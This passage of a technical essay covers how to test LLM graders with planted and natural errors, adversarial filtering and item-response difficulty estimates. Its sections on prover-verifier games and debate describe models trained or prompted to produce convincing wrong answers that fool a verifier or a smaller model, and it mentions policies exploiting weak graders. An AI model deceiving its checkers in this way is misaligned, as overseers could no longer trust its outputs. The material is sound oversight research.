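The fix rates of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were about 13 to 14 percentage points lower for accidental bugs than for deliberate ones. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, did slightly better on the accidental bugs.

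These figures measure how hard the bugs are to fix, not how hard they are to notice. Each model received a description of the problem based on the failing tests, so it started with information a grader would have to find. The accidental bugs also came with larger changes, averaging 4,376 tokens across 4.2 files, compared with 435 tokens across 1.3 files for the deliberate ones. A model fixing an accidental bug therefore had about ten times as much changed code to search, which alone could explain the difference.

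The other columns are also evidence against a simple rule that natural errors are harder. All three models fixed fewer of Claude's deliberate bugs than of the bugs made by undoing human changes, although the difference for GPT-5 was less than a point.

The method is still worth borrowing because it produces errors that nobody designed. In the invented example, a developer could ask a model to shorten the good answer to 60 words for a busy clinician. Some of the shorter versions would keep the 87% and lose the condition that makes it true. Someone would have to check every version, but the original answer would show what to look for.

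### Natural bugs that someone had already caught

McAleese and colleagues also compared natural and inserted bugs directly and found that the inserted ones were harder for people to catch, even though they were more severe on average. People reviewing code were more likely to write a complete criticism when the bug was natural than when a contractor had inserted it.

The researchers chose the bugs in a way that favours this result. The natural bugs came from answers that a reviewer had already marked down for a clear problem, so at least one person had caught each one. But contractors were supposed to keep revising an inserted bug until a critic model missed it at least once.

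An invented case shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose half of all natural bugs are easy, with reviewers catching 80% of them, and half are hard, with reviewers catching 20%. A reviewer then catches 50% of natural bugs overall. But easy bugs make up 80% of those that the first reviewer caught, so a second, equally skilled reviewer will catch

$$0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 68\%$$

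of that set. If reviewers catch 60% of inserted bugs, the inserted bugs look harder than the natural ones in the set, although they are easier than natural bugs in general.

There is some evidence that natural errors missed by a first reviewer are common. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors who read the claim agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a criticism to read, a second contractor rated a supposedly flawless answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The difference overstates what people miss, because the 24% figure covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged and its claims may have swayed the contractors. Even so, a collection of detected bugs would contain none of the errors that the first reviewer missed.

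The researchers also sampled ChatGPT many times on difficult programming problems and paired programs that passed the tests with programs that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which program in each pair was correct, without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and criticisms from an early critic model did not help them significantly. So natural errors can be very hard to detect when the sample isn't limited to errors that someone has already caught.

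### Who made the mistake

*RealMath-Eval* can look like evidence about planting because it compares real students' work with "synthetic" solutions, but the synthetic solutions also contain natural errors. The researchers asked a range of models to solve the same 14 school mathematics problems while posing as students. Unless the role led some models to make mistakes on purpose, both sets contain errors by someone or something trying to solve the problem. Experts marked 224 solutions of each kind, and four language-model judges then marked them using the same rubrics:

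| Judge | Mean squared error, model-written | Mean squared error, students | Wrong by 2+ points, model-written | Wrong by 2+ points, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's mark and the expert's. When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the error was only 0.18, so unclear rubrics can't explain much of the judges' difficulty.

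*RealMath-Eval* therefore shows that it matters who made the error. Rewriting the solutions in a different style did not close the gap, which suggests that the judges struggled more with the reasoning than with the wording. The students also made more varied mistakes, and their next steps were harder for a separate language model to predict.

For a validation suite, this could make the gap smaller or even negative. An expert's planted error may reflect a human misunderstanding that is rare in model-written text, while the policy's errors are more familiar to the grader. The effect may be weaker for planted errors, though, because the students wrote whole solutions and an expert usually changes only a few sentences of a model's answer. The comparison is also weak evidence about errors planted by a language model, because those errors come from a model, as the policy's do.

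### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

When a model makes an error itself, the model's strength has a large effect on how easy the error is to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 language models solve problems and then judge the solutions of all 15. The judges worked through each solution without a rubric or reference answer and called it correct or incorrect. The researchers then checked these verdicts against the known answers.

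Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same general pattern in mathematics, factual questions and verbal reasoning. The researchers compared rejection rates only on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so differences in the problems don't explain the gap.

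A separate language model looked for surface errors that judges could notice, such as a solution contradicting itself, and found fewer of them as the models got stronger. In the examples the researchers studied, a strong model would overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so the solution was consistent but wrong.

Problem difficulty, by contrast, had no consistent effect on how often judges rejected wrong solutions. This suggests that the low scores on Pandit and colleagues' Olympiad problems may be due more to the stronger models that wrote the solutions than to the harder problems.

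Given these results, the size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on who plants the errors and how capable the policy is. Suppose the policy is a small model that derives 27% in the invented example and then calls the disease more likely than not. A strong model asked to plant an error might produce the consistent 26.5% variant, which is harder to catch. The planted errors would then have the higher false-pass rate, making the gap negative. If the policy is strong, its own errors are more likely to be the consistent ones, especially if the planted errors contain contradictions.

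When Wu and colleagues prompted language models to insert errors, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or made one that looked implausible. Such errors are easy to catch, so even a few lower the false-pass rate on planted errors, though newer models may produce them less often.

The rejection rates themselves are less useful now, because most of the models date from 2024 and stronger graders are available. A rubric should also help by specifying what to look for. For the 87% variant, a criterion could require a warning about repeated errors, which a judge without a rubric would have to think of itself.

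### Mistakes that the policy and grader share

A model that plants an error usually starts from the right answer and changes something. The policy makes errors where it fails to find the right answer, and a grader similar to the policy may fail in the same places.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy:

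$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would do so. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would produce.

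The researchers then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to the same questions, without a reference answer. The judges gave models higher scores the more those models resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that credit was deserved, because a model that resembles an accurate judge is likely to be accurate too. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they were still significant for every judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

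An invented calculation shows how shared mistakes could produce a gap within a single type of error. Suppose a grader would itself get 20 of 100 questions wrong. It passes every wrong answer to those 20 questions and 2% of wrong answers to the others. If a developer plants one error in an answer to each question, the false-pass rate is

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 21.6\%$$

The policy gets 30 of the questions wrong, and 15 of them are among the grader's 20. The false-pass rate on its errors is therefore

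$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 51\%$$

If the policy's mistakes were unrelated to the grader's, only about six of the 30 would fall among the grader's 20, and the two false-pass rates would be the same.

Choosing a grader from another developer may help less than it seems. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation based on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish how often a rubric grader will share a policy's errors. A rubric and a reference answer should reduce the problem, since the grader doesn't have to answer the question by itself. They help least on criteria that leave most of the judgement to the grader, such as whether an answer "states all relevant assumptions".

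When the same model serves as grader and policy, it may also overlook its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text, with everything else unchanged. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the researchers report a "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning that models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often make the correction but didn't attempt it.

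This probably explains little of the gap for rubric graders. A grader receives the answer as text to check, much like a user's message, even if the same model wrote the answer earlier. The explanation also can't account for the drop Wu and colleagues found, because they put both planted and natural errors in the model's own text. Shared mistakes are a better explanation, since moving an answer to a new conversation doesn't give the grader knowledge the policy lacked.

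### How training can widen the gap

The gap a developer measures before training may not last, because training removes the errors that the grader catches. Suppose the grader passes 5% of one kind of error and 70% of another, and the policy's first 100 errors include 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second. The grader passes 4 of the first kind and 14 of the second, so its false-pass rate is 18%.

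Now suppose that training removes nine-tenths of the first kind and none of the second. Of the 28 errors that remain, 8 are of the first kind and 20 of the second, and the false-pass rate becomes

$$\frac{8 \times 5\% + 20 \times 70\%}{28} \approx 51\%$$

The policy now makes far fewer errors, and the grader is no worse at detecting either kind. The false-pass rate on the policy's errors nearly triples because most of the remaining errors are the kind the grader tends to pass. The suite's planted errors stay the same, so the false-pass rate on them doesn't change, and the gap between the two rates grows by 33 points.

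This calculation leaves out new errors. Training can also make the second kind of error more common by rewarding it, as may have happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak grader. A gap measured on the untrained policy's mistakes is therefore likely to be smaller than the gap later in training, unless the developer improves the grader in the meantime.

### A comparison with matched errors

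None of these studies compares planted and policy errors of the same type under a rubric grader. A developer who has already collected and repaired some of the policy's mistakes can make the comparison directly:

1. Take a policy answer that fails one criterion, along with the expert's repaired version.
2. Give the repaired version to a model or a second expert who has not seen the original mistake. Ask for an error of the same type that fails the same criterion.
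3. Have an expert confirm that both flawed answers fail that criterion and no other.
4. Run the grader on both flawed answers and the repaired one, with the same settings as in training.

Each pair then shares a question, a criterion and most of its wording. The mix of types is the same on both sides, so any difference in false-pass rates comes from within types. The repaired answer serves as a control.

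Suppose a developer builds 100 pairs and gets these results:

| | Grader passes planted error | Grader catches planted error |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes policy error** | 5 | 17 |
| **Grader catches policy error** | 3 | 75 |

The grader misses 22% of the policy's errors and 8% of the planted ones, a difference of 14 points. Only the 20 pairs in which it catches one error and misses the other help show whether one kind is harder to detect. It misses the policy's error in 17 of these pairs and the planted error in 3. If the two kinds were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The size of the difference is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 22 points.

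The developer may learn more from reading the 17 pairs in which the grader missed only the policy's error than from the average. If the policy keeps leaving out a condition that the planted errors never involve, the developer can add that type of error to the suite. If the two errors in a pair look equally subtle to an expert, it is more likely that the grader shares the policy's mistake, and it is worth trying a grader from a different model family on the same pairs.

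Reviewers will have missed some of the policy's errors. If the grader tends to miss the same ones, the true gap is larger than the gap measured on the pairs.

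## Controlling how subtle an error is

When planted errors are too easy to catch, a grader looks better than it is, so developers need some control over how hard the errors are to detect. Making errors more serious or edits smaller doesn't provide that control. Deleting "not" from "do not start treatment yet" changes one word and makes the advice dangerous, but almost any grader will notice. A 100-word paragraph can get past a careful reader if it works out the effect of a second test correctly but relies on an unstated assumption.

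A suite should therefore record three things about each variant: its subtlety (how often a stated set of reviewers misses the error), its severity (how many points the variant should lose under the rubric), and the size of the edit. Three variants of the invented example show how these can differ. The first gives the test's sensitivity, 90%, as the chance of disease after a positive result and ignores prevalence. The second is the 26.5% variant, which applies the false-positive rate to everyone. The third is the 87% variant, which recommends repeating the same test and never mentions independence. Suppose each keeps the rest of the base answer, and the prevalence criterion has the clearer wording suggested earlier.

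| Variant | Edit | Points lost | Effect on the patient | Likely subtlety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Derivation removed, figure changed | 9 of 15 | May start treatment after one positive result | Low |
| 26.5% | A few numbers and a phrase | 4 of 15 | None, since the figure is off by 0.4 points | High |
| 87% | Advice rewritten | 4 of 15 | May start treatment that a different test would have prevented | High without the rubric, lower with it |

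The 90% variant is the most severe and the least subtle. The other two lose the same number of points, although only the 87% variant could harm anyone. If that seems wrong, the rubric's weights need changing.

Which of these two is subtler depends on the reviewer. Without a rubric, the 87% variant is probably harder to catch, because all its numbers are right and the reviewer has to think of independence unprompted. With the rubric, the grader only has to look for the warning that the second-test criterion requires. To catch the 26.5% variant, it has to notice that 50 false positives should be 49, even though the final figure is acceptable. These are guesses until someone tests the variants on real reviewers, so any statement about subtlety should name the reviewers.

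### Choosing the type of error

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared how often people and models notice three types of error in step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about a picture and a short text. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that reads images, wrote the explanations. After checking that these were sound, the researchers followed fixed editing rules to remove a necessary step, add a contradiction or invent a detail.

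Each of 800 people recruited online read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. Six models were also worst at detecting missing steps. Depending on the model, they detected 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of invented details and 30% to 68% of missing steps.

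People also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their successes were probably luck. If they raised false alarms equally often when they had missed the real error, the share of omissions they truly noticed was

$$\frac{0.394 - 0.155}{1 - 0.155} \approx 28\%$$

The same correction gives about 63% for contradictions.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how many omissions the models caught. They caught 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations with both. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. The prompt that listed error types therefore had the best Youden's index, at 0.59, compared with 0.40 for the omission prompt and 0.11 for the generic one.

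A rubric works much like the list of error types, so a developer who wants subtle omissions should choose ones that fall under broad criteria, such as "states all relevant assumptions". Some of these variants may not be wrong. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have accepted some explanations because the missing step seemed too obvious to mention.

Tone also affects how subtle an error is. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. A developer can therefore use confident wording to make the same error harder to notice, but the base answer must have the same tone. Otherwise a grader could identify the altered answer by its tone alone.

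A second study suggests that it also matters how far an error is from the evidence against it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Pixtral-Large, an open model, proposed the errors as find-and-replace edits, and Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in place elsewhere in the paper or its figures. Automated checks and a further review confirmed that a reviewer could detect each error. Pixtral-Large and another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then reviewed the papers with and without their figures:

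| Type of error | Example | Detected by Pixtral-Large (text only / with figures) | Detected by Qwen2.5-VL (text only / with figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | "Significantly outperforms", with p = 0.08 | 67% / 71% | 28% / 17% |
| Contradictory number | A speed-up of 2.5 in the abstract and 2.25 in the results | 36% / 20% | 1% / 3% |
| Reversed trend | Accuracy "degrades with depth", but the tables show a rise | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

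A reviewer can spot the invalid claim within one sentence, but has to compare contradictory numbers and reversed trends with a distant passage or table. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because Pixtral-Large still caught some of the contradictory numbers. The rates are also rough, since 145 errors across eight subtypes average only about 18 each.

Across all types, the two models detected 12.1% of the errors. Instructing them to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Even the higher rate is weak evidence about rubric graders, because the models were asked to write a general review and may have passed over errors they could have found if asked. Pixtral-Large's detection rates were higher, possibly in part because it had proposed the errors, or because it also judged whether each review had found the planted error and may have been lenient towards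 its own reviews. However, Alharbi rechecked 63 of its verdicts and agreed with 92.1% of them.

### Limiting the edit

Alharbi's errors were all small edits, but detection rates ranged from 0% to 71%. So limiting the size of an edit doesn't determine how subtle the error will be, though it does leave less room for accidental clues.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a multiple-choice test of common sense, provides some evidence that longer wrong answers are easier to spot. Each question gives the start of a passage and four endings, one real and three written by a language model. In questions from video captions, the endings averaged 13 tokens, and people at first identified the real one only 60% of the time. In questions from how-to articles, the endings averaged 41 tokens, and people were right 93.5% of the time. The researchers suspected that the longer endings gave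 the model three times as many chances to make a visible mistake. Today's models write long passages much better than the one they used, but each new sentence could still add a second error.

A limit that is too tight can make errors easier to catch, because it leaves no room to carry the error through the rest of the answer.

### Choosing errors that a model finds probable

An odd phrase attracts attention, so a developer might generate many candidate errors and keep those that a language model considers likely text. For a passage of $n$ tokens, the usual measure is the average log-probability

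$$\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid \text{everything before } w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$th token. Suppose the policy has written "the probability of disease is about" and assigns 60% to the continuation "27%", 12% to "95%", 2% to "26.5%" and 0.01% to "43%". This measure would favour 95% as the planted error and rule out 43%, which is sensible if the aim is to imitate the policy's mistakes. But a grader with a reference answer will catch 95% at once. Probability indicates how natural a mistake is, and natural mistakes can be obvious. The measure also gives a high score to harmless rewording, and it has nothing to score when the error is an omission.

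*SWAG* (2018), the predecessor of HellaSwag, started with 1,023 machine-written wrong endings for each question and filtered them down to nine, partly by the probability a language model assigned them. BERT, a stronger language model, soon scored over 86% on the finished test. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the endings and not the start of the passage, where guessing would score 25%. The wrong endings had a recognisable style that the weaker models used in filtering had missed. A developer who selects errors by probability should therefore use a model at least as strong as the grader, or the grader may detect the style instead of the error.

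### Keeping only the errors that a reviewer misses

A more direct method is to run a reviewer on every candidate and discard the errors it catches. McAleese and colleagues' contractors did something similar when they revised bugs until a critic missed them. This makes the suite harder, but its false-pass rate no longer estimates anything useful to the developer.

Suppose a grader misses 5% of the time on nine-tenths of the candidate errors and 60% of the time on the rest. Its average miss rate is

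$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 10.5\%$$

The developer runs the grader three times on each error and keeps those it misses at least once. An easy error survives with probability $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ and a hard one with probability $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$. Hard errors now make up about 42% of the suite instead of 10%, and the average miss rate on a fresh try is

$$0.58 \times 5\% + 0.42 \times 60\% \approx 28\%$$

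| What the developer measures | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| The grader on all candidates | 10.5% |
| The grader on the kept errors, with fresh tries | 28% |
| The grader on the kept errors, counting the three original tries | 47% |
| An equally good grader with unrelated mistakes, on the kept errors | 10.5% |

Counting the original tries is worst, because those misses are the reason the errors are in the suite. The last row shows that the suite is biased against the grader used for filtering, which looks almost three times as bad as another equally good grader. Real graders share some mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller.

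The developer can still recover the original rate by saving a random sample of the discarded errors. In this example, the grader misses about 5.5% of the discarded errors, which make up 78% of the candidates. Weighting the miss rates for the kept and discarded errors by group size gives the original 10.5%.

Benchmark designers have used this method, known as adversarial filtering, for years. To build HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues split the questions at random, trained BERT on one part to distinguish real endings from generated ones, and replaced the generated endings that BERT easily recognised in the other part. They repeated this with a new random split each time until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. People then removed generated endings that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the finished benchmark, and no model of the time reached 50%.

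BERT still had the highest score of any model on HellaSwag, 47.3%, even though it had been used to filter the wrong answers. But its lead over an older model was about 28 points on SWAG and only 14 on HellaSwag, so the filtering may have been unfair to BERT. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests differ in other ways and scores near the guessing rate have little room to fall.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this more thoroughly. They filtered four existing benchmarks with each of 18 language models, then scored all 18 on what remained. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models, partly because strong filters pushed the scores close together. On one benchmark where most models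 had scored between 80% and 90%, none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

A filtered suite is therefore good for finding weaknesses but unreliable for ranking graders, even when the filter model isn't one of them. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which should at least spread the disadvantage. The developer should also keep candidate graders out of the filter or report their results separately.

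### Training a model to write convincing wrong answers

Filtering can only select from errors that somebody has already written. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to produce errors that fool a checker. Their main aim was to get clearer solutions to school mathematics problems, and the deceptive model was part of the method. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should be correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role it should be wrong and convincing. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. Training goes in rounds:

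1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from that verifier, assigning it a role at random for each problem.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again with fresh copies of both models.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. The most successful reward was

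$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits its role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A sneaky solution fits its role if its final answer is wrong, which a program can check. The fixed penalty for unconvincing solutions makes the prover learn to be convincing first. When the researchers tried a reward that prioritised fitting the role instead, the sneaky solutions quickly developed a distinctive style, and the verifier could presumably learn to recognise that style instead of the mistakes.

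In early rounds, the sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks. One began by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". Later solutions were mostly sound, with a flaw in one place. In a problem about paint, the prover divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. It therefore concluded that four gallons were needed instead of three, and the remaining steps followed correctly. In GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions, the average portion likewise became more valid over the rounds, while the worst stayed very poor.

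The later solutions also had fewer stylistic clues. In the first round, a very small classifier learned to separate helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than guessing. These results are more useful than a single accuracy figure, like the one for tampered code, because they show the clues fading during training.

There is only weak evidence that people found the later solutions harder to judge. Ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on sneaky ones fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues describe this pilot as potentially flawed. Some late solutions also had obvious errors. One from the third round includes the claims that November has 11 days and that 28 minus 11 is 14. The prover had learned to fool a small verifier,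 and a strong grader may easily catch such errors.

Making the verifier as large as the prover didn't solve this. The verifier then failed to become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a prover of similar ability can predict the verifier's mistakes.

A successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), makes a change that is useful for test suites by giving the sneaky model the correct answer. The model then no longer has to solve the problem just to avoid being right by accident. The sneaky model needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The models were small and old (Llama-2-7b as the writer and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier), and the researchers didn't test the errors on people.

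Prompting alone can produce some convincing wrong answers, but not many. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told the correct answer to a difficult science question and instructed to defend a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that didn't know this, could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. At these rates, a developer would need roughly 1,100 to 1,600 attempts to collect 100 wrong answers that fool Haiku.

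Training might raise that yield, but it is hard to do when answers are graded with a rubric. Kirchner's method depends on a program that can check whether the final answer is wrong, and no program can check whether advice about a second test is adequate. If another language model judged the advice, the writer could be rewarded for good advice that the judge wrongly rejects. For most developers, prompting a strong model and measuring the results will be more practical.

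### Measuring difficulty after the fact

None of these methods reliably produces an error of a chosen subtlety, so the developer has to measure how subtle each error is. The simplest measure is the share of graders on a panel that miss it, but the same error will seem subtler if the graders are weak than if they are strong.

Examiners have a standard solution in the Rasch model, which estimates the ability of each grader and the difficulty of each item together. The probability that grader $i$ catches the error in variant $j$ is

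$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the grader's ability and $b_j$ is the variant's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. With invented difficulties for graders that see the rubric, the three variants might look like this:

| Variant | Difficulty $b$ | Caught by a weak grader ($\theta = 0$) | Caught by a strong grader ($\theta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
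| 90% | −2 | 88% | 98% |
| 87% | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 26.5% | 2 | 12% | 50% |

These estimates let the developer choose variants that cover a range of difficulties and compare graders that saw different variants, as long as both graders saw some of the same ones. The 90% variant would barely distinguish these two graders, whereas the 87% variant separates them by 46 points.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, fitted a version of this model to 17 open language models that graded real students' science answers. When they split the data in half to test the estimates, abilities were almost identical in the two halves (correlations above 0.99), but difficulties matched less closely (about 0.79). This makes sense, because each half of the panel had only eight or nine models to judge an answer's difficulty.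 A developer with four or five graders can sort variants into easy, medium and hard, but shouldn't trust finer distinctions.

The model assumes that every grader finds the same items hard. Whether the 87% or the 26.5% variant is harder may depend on whether graders have the rubric, so the developer should fit the model separately for each condition. Cong and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding a term for how well each grader does on each question.

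The data must also include good answers, or a harsh grader will seem good at spotting errors. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which can include a separate term for each rater's strictness.

Another common extension multiplies $\theta_i - b_j$ by the item's discrimination, $a_j$. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this form for yes-or-no criteria. A high value means the item sharply separates strong graders from weak ones. If the value is near zero, strong and weak graders miss the error about equally often, and someone should find out why before adding the variant to the suite.

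### Where subtlety turns into doubt

The hardest items in a data set are often the ones with the worst labels. In one of Cong and colleagues' data sets, the most robust model was right on only 16.6% of the hardest fifth of answers, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible grades. The low score is partly circular, because the hardest fifth consists of the answers that most models got wrong. But answers with wrong expert labels would also end up in that group.

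Filtering concentrates bad labels for the same reason. Suppose that 3% of the candidates in the earlier calculation are correct answers labelled as wrong, and that the grader rightly passes 95% of them. The filter keeps all that pass, but only 22% of the real errors, so mislabelled answers make up about 12% of the finished suite. Phang and colleagues similarly found in real data that the stronger the filter, the less human annotators had agreed about the examples it kept. The researchers couldn't tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

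Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, distinguish hard items from mislabelled ones. Stronger models agree with the label more often than weaker models on hard items, but less often on mislabelled ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once assuming that an extremely able model would always agree with the label and once assuming that it never would, and compared how well each version matched the data. They used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones were mislabelled.

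GPT-5.4 based that judgement on the combined views of several strong models, so the 95% partly measures agreement among strong models. An expert should still check a suspicious item before anyone discards it. Few developers can run 114 graders, but a variant that weak graders reject and strong graders accept should also go to an expert. Land and Bikel list planted errors among the causes of bad labels, because a response can contain the planted flaw and still be better than the one labelled correct.

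The 26.5% variant is close to this limit, and adding this sentence would push it over: "Since nearly everyone tested is healthy, the false positives are roughly 5% of the whole group." The calculation and result would stay the same, but the mistake would become a reasonable, stated approximation. One expert might still mark it down for imprecision while another gives full credit, so passing this answer can't count as a false pass.

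The blind review used to check planted errors can find such cases if several experts take part and the developer compares their verdicts before and after somebody explains the error:

| Before the explanation | After the explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts catch it | All agree that it is an error | Keep it as an easier item |
| Most experts miss it | All agree that it is an error | Keep it as a subtle item |
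| Any result | They still disagree | Reword the criterion or remove the variant |

The explanation may sway the experts, so each should give the second verdict independently. Some explanations should also describe harmless edits as errors. An expert who accepts these is too easily persuaded for their verdict to settle a label.

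## Combining the sources and reading the results

Planted errors show which criteria and types of error a grader misses, because the developer can make as many of each as the test needs. Only a random sample of the policy's own mistakes can estimate how often those errors will occur in training. Errors kept because they fooled a grader help find its worst failures, but that selection distorts any rate measured on them.

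| Source | Cost | Label certainty | Realism | Control of subtlety | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors written by experts | High, for writing and a second opinion | High, since the writer knows the error | Realistic human mistakes, which the policy may not make | Fair, since experts misjudge what graders find hard | Testing criteria that need specialist knowledge |
| Errors inserted by models | Low to write, moderate to check | Good, if someone checks every variant | Depends on the model and the prompt | Fair, since the type is easier to set than the difficulty | Covering every criterion and type of error |
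| Random sample of policy errors | High, for finding and labelling | Lower, since reviewers miss some errors | High, for that version of the policy | None | Estimating the rate that training will meet |
| Filtered or adversarial errors | Extra grading or searching | Low, since wrong labels collect here | Often low | High, but only against the model used to filter | Looking for the worst failures |

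If a developer can afford only one batch of expert labels, it is usually best used on the policy's own errors. A model can plant errors in answers, but only expert labels on the policy's own errors can show how often the grader misses them. The labeled sample has to be random, or the developer has to weight it to correct for how it was drawn.

### Reading an invented suite

Suppose a developer tests one grader on 750 flawed variants, each failing a single criterion:

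| Source | Variants | Passed | False-pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 200 | 24 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
| Inserted by models | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Policy errors, random sample | 150 | 33 | 22% | 16% to 29% |
| All together | 750 | 77 | 10% | 8% to 13% |

The last row uses the most variants but is the least useful. Its interval excludes 22%, the best estimate of the rate to expect in training. The pooled rate also depends on how many variants of each kind the developer made. If the developer added 1,000 more inserted errors and the grader still passed 5% of them, the pooled rate would fall to 7% without any change in the grader.

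The intervals come from Wilson's formula. If the grader passes a share $\hat p$ of $n$ variants, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down when misses are rare. For one miss in 60, its lower limit is below zero, while Wilson's limits are 0.3% and 8.9%.

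A grader that passes none of 60 variants may still have a false-pass rate of about 5%, because a grader with that rate would catch all 60 about 4.6% of the time. After no misses in $n$ trials, the upper limit is about $3/n$. (Wilson's formula gives 6% here because it leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.) The same rule applies to checks on labels. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked two rubric experts to review 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, one of their reference graders. Neither found a mistake, but the error rate could still be about 6%.

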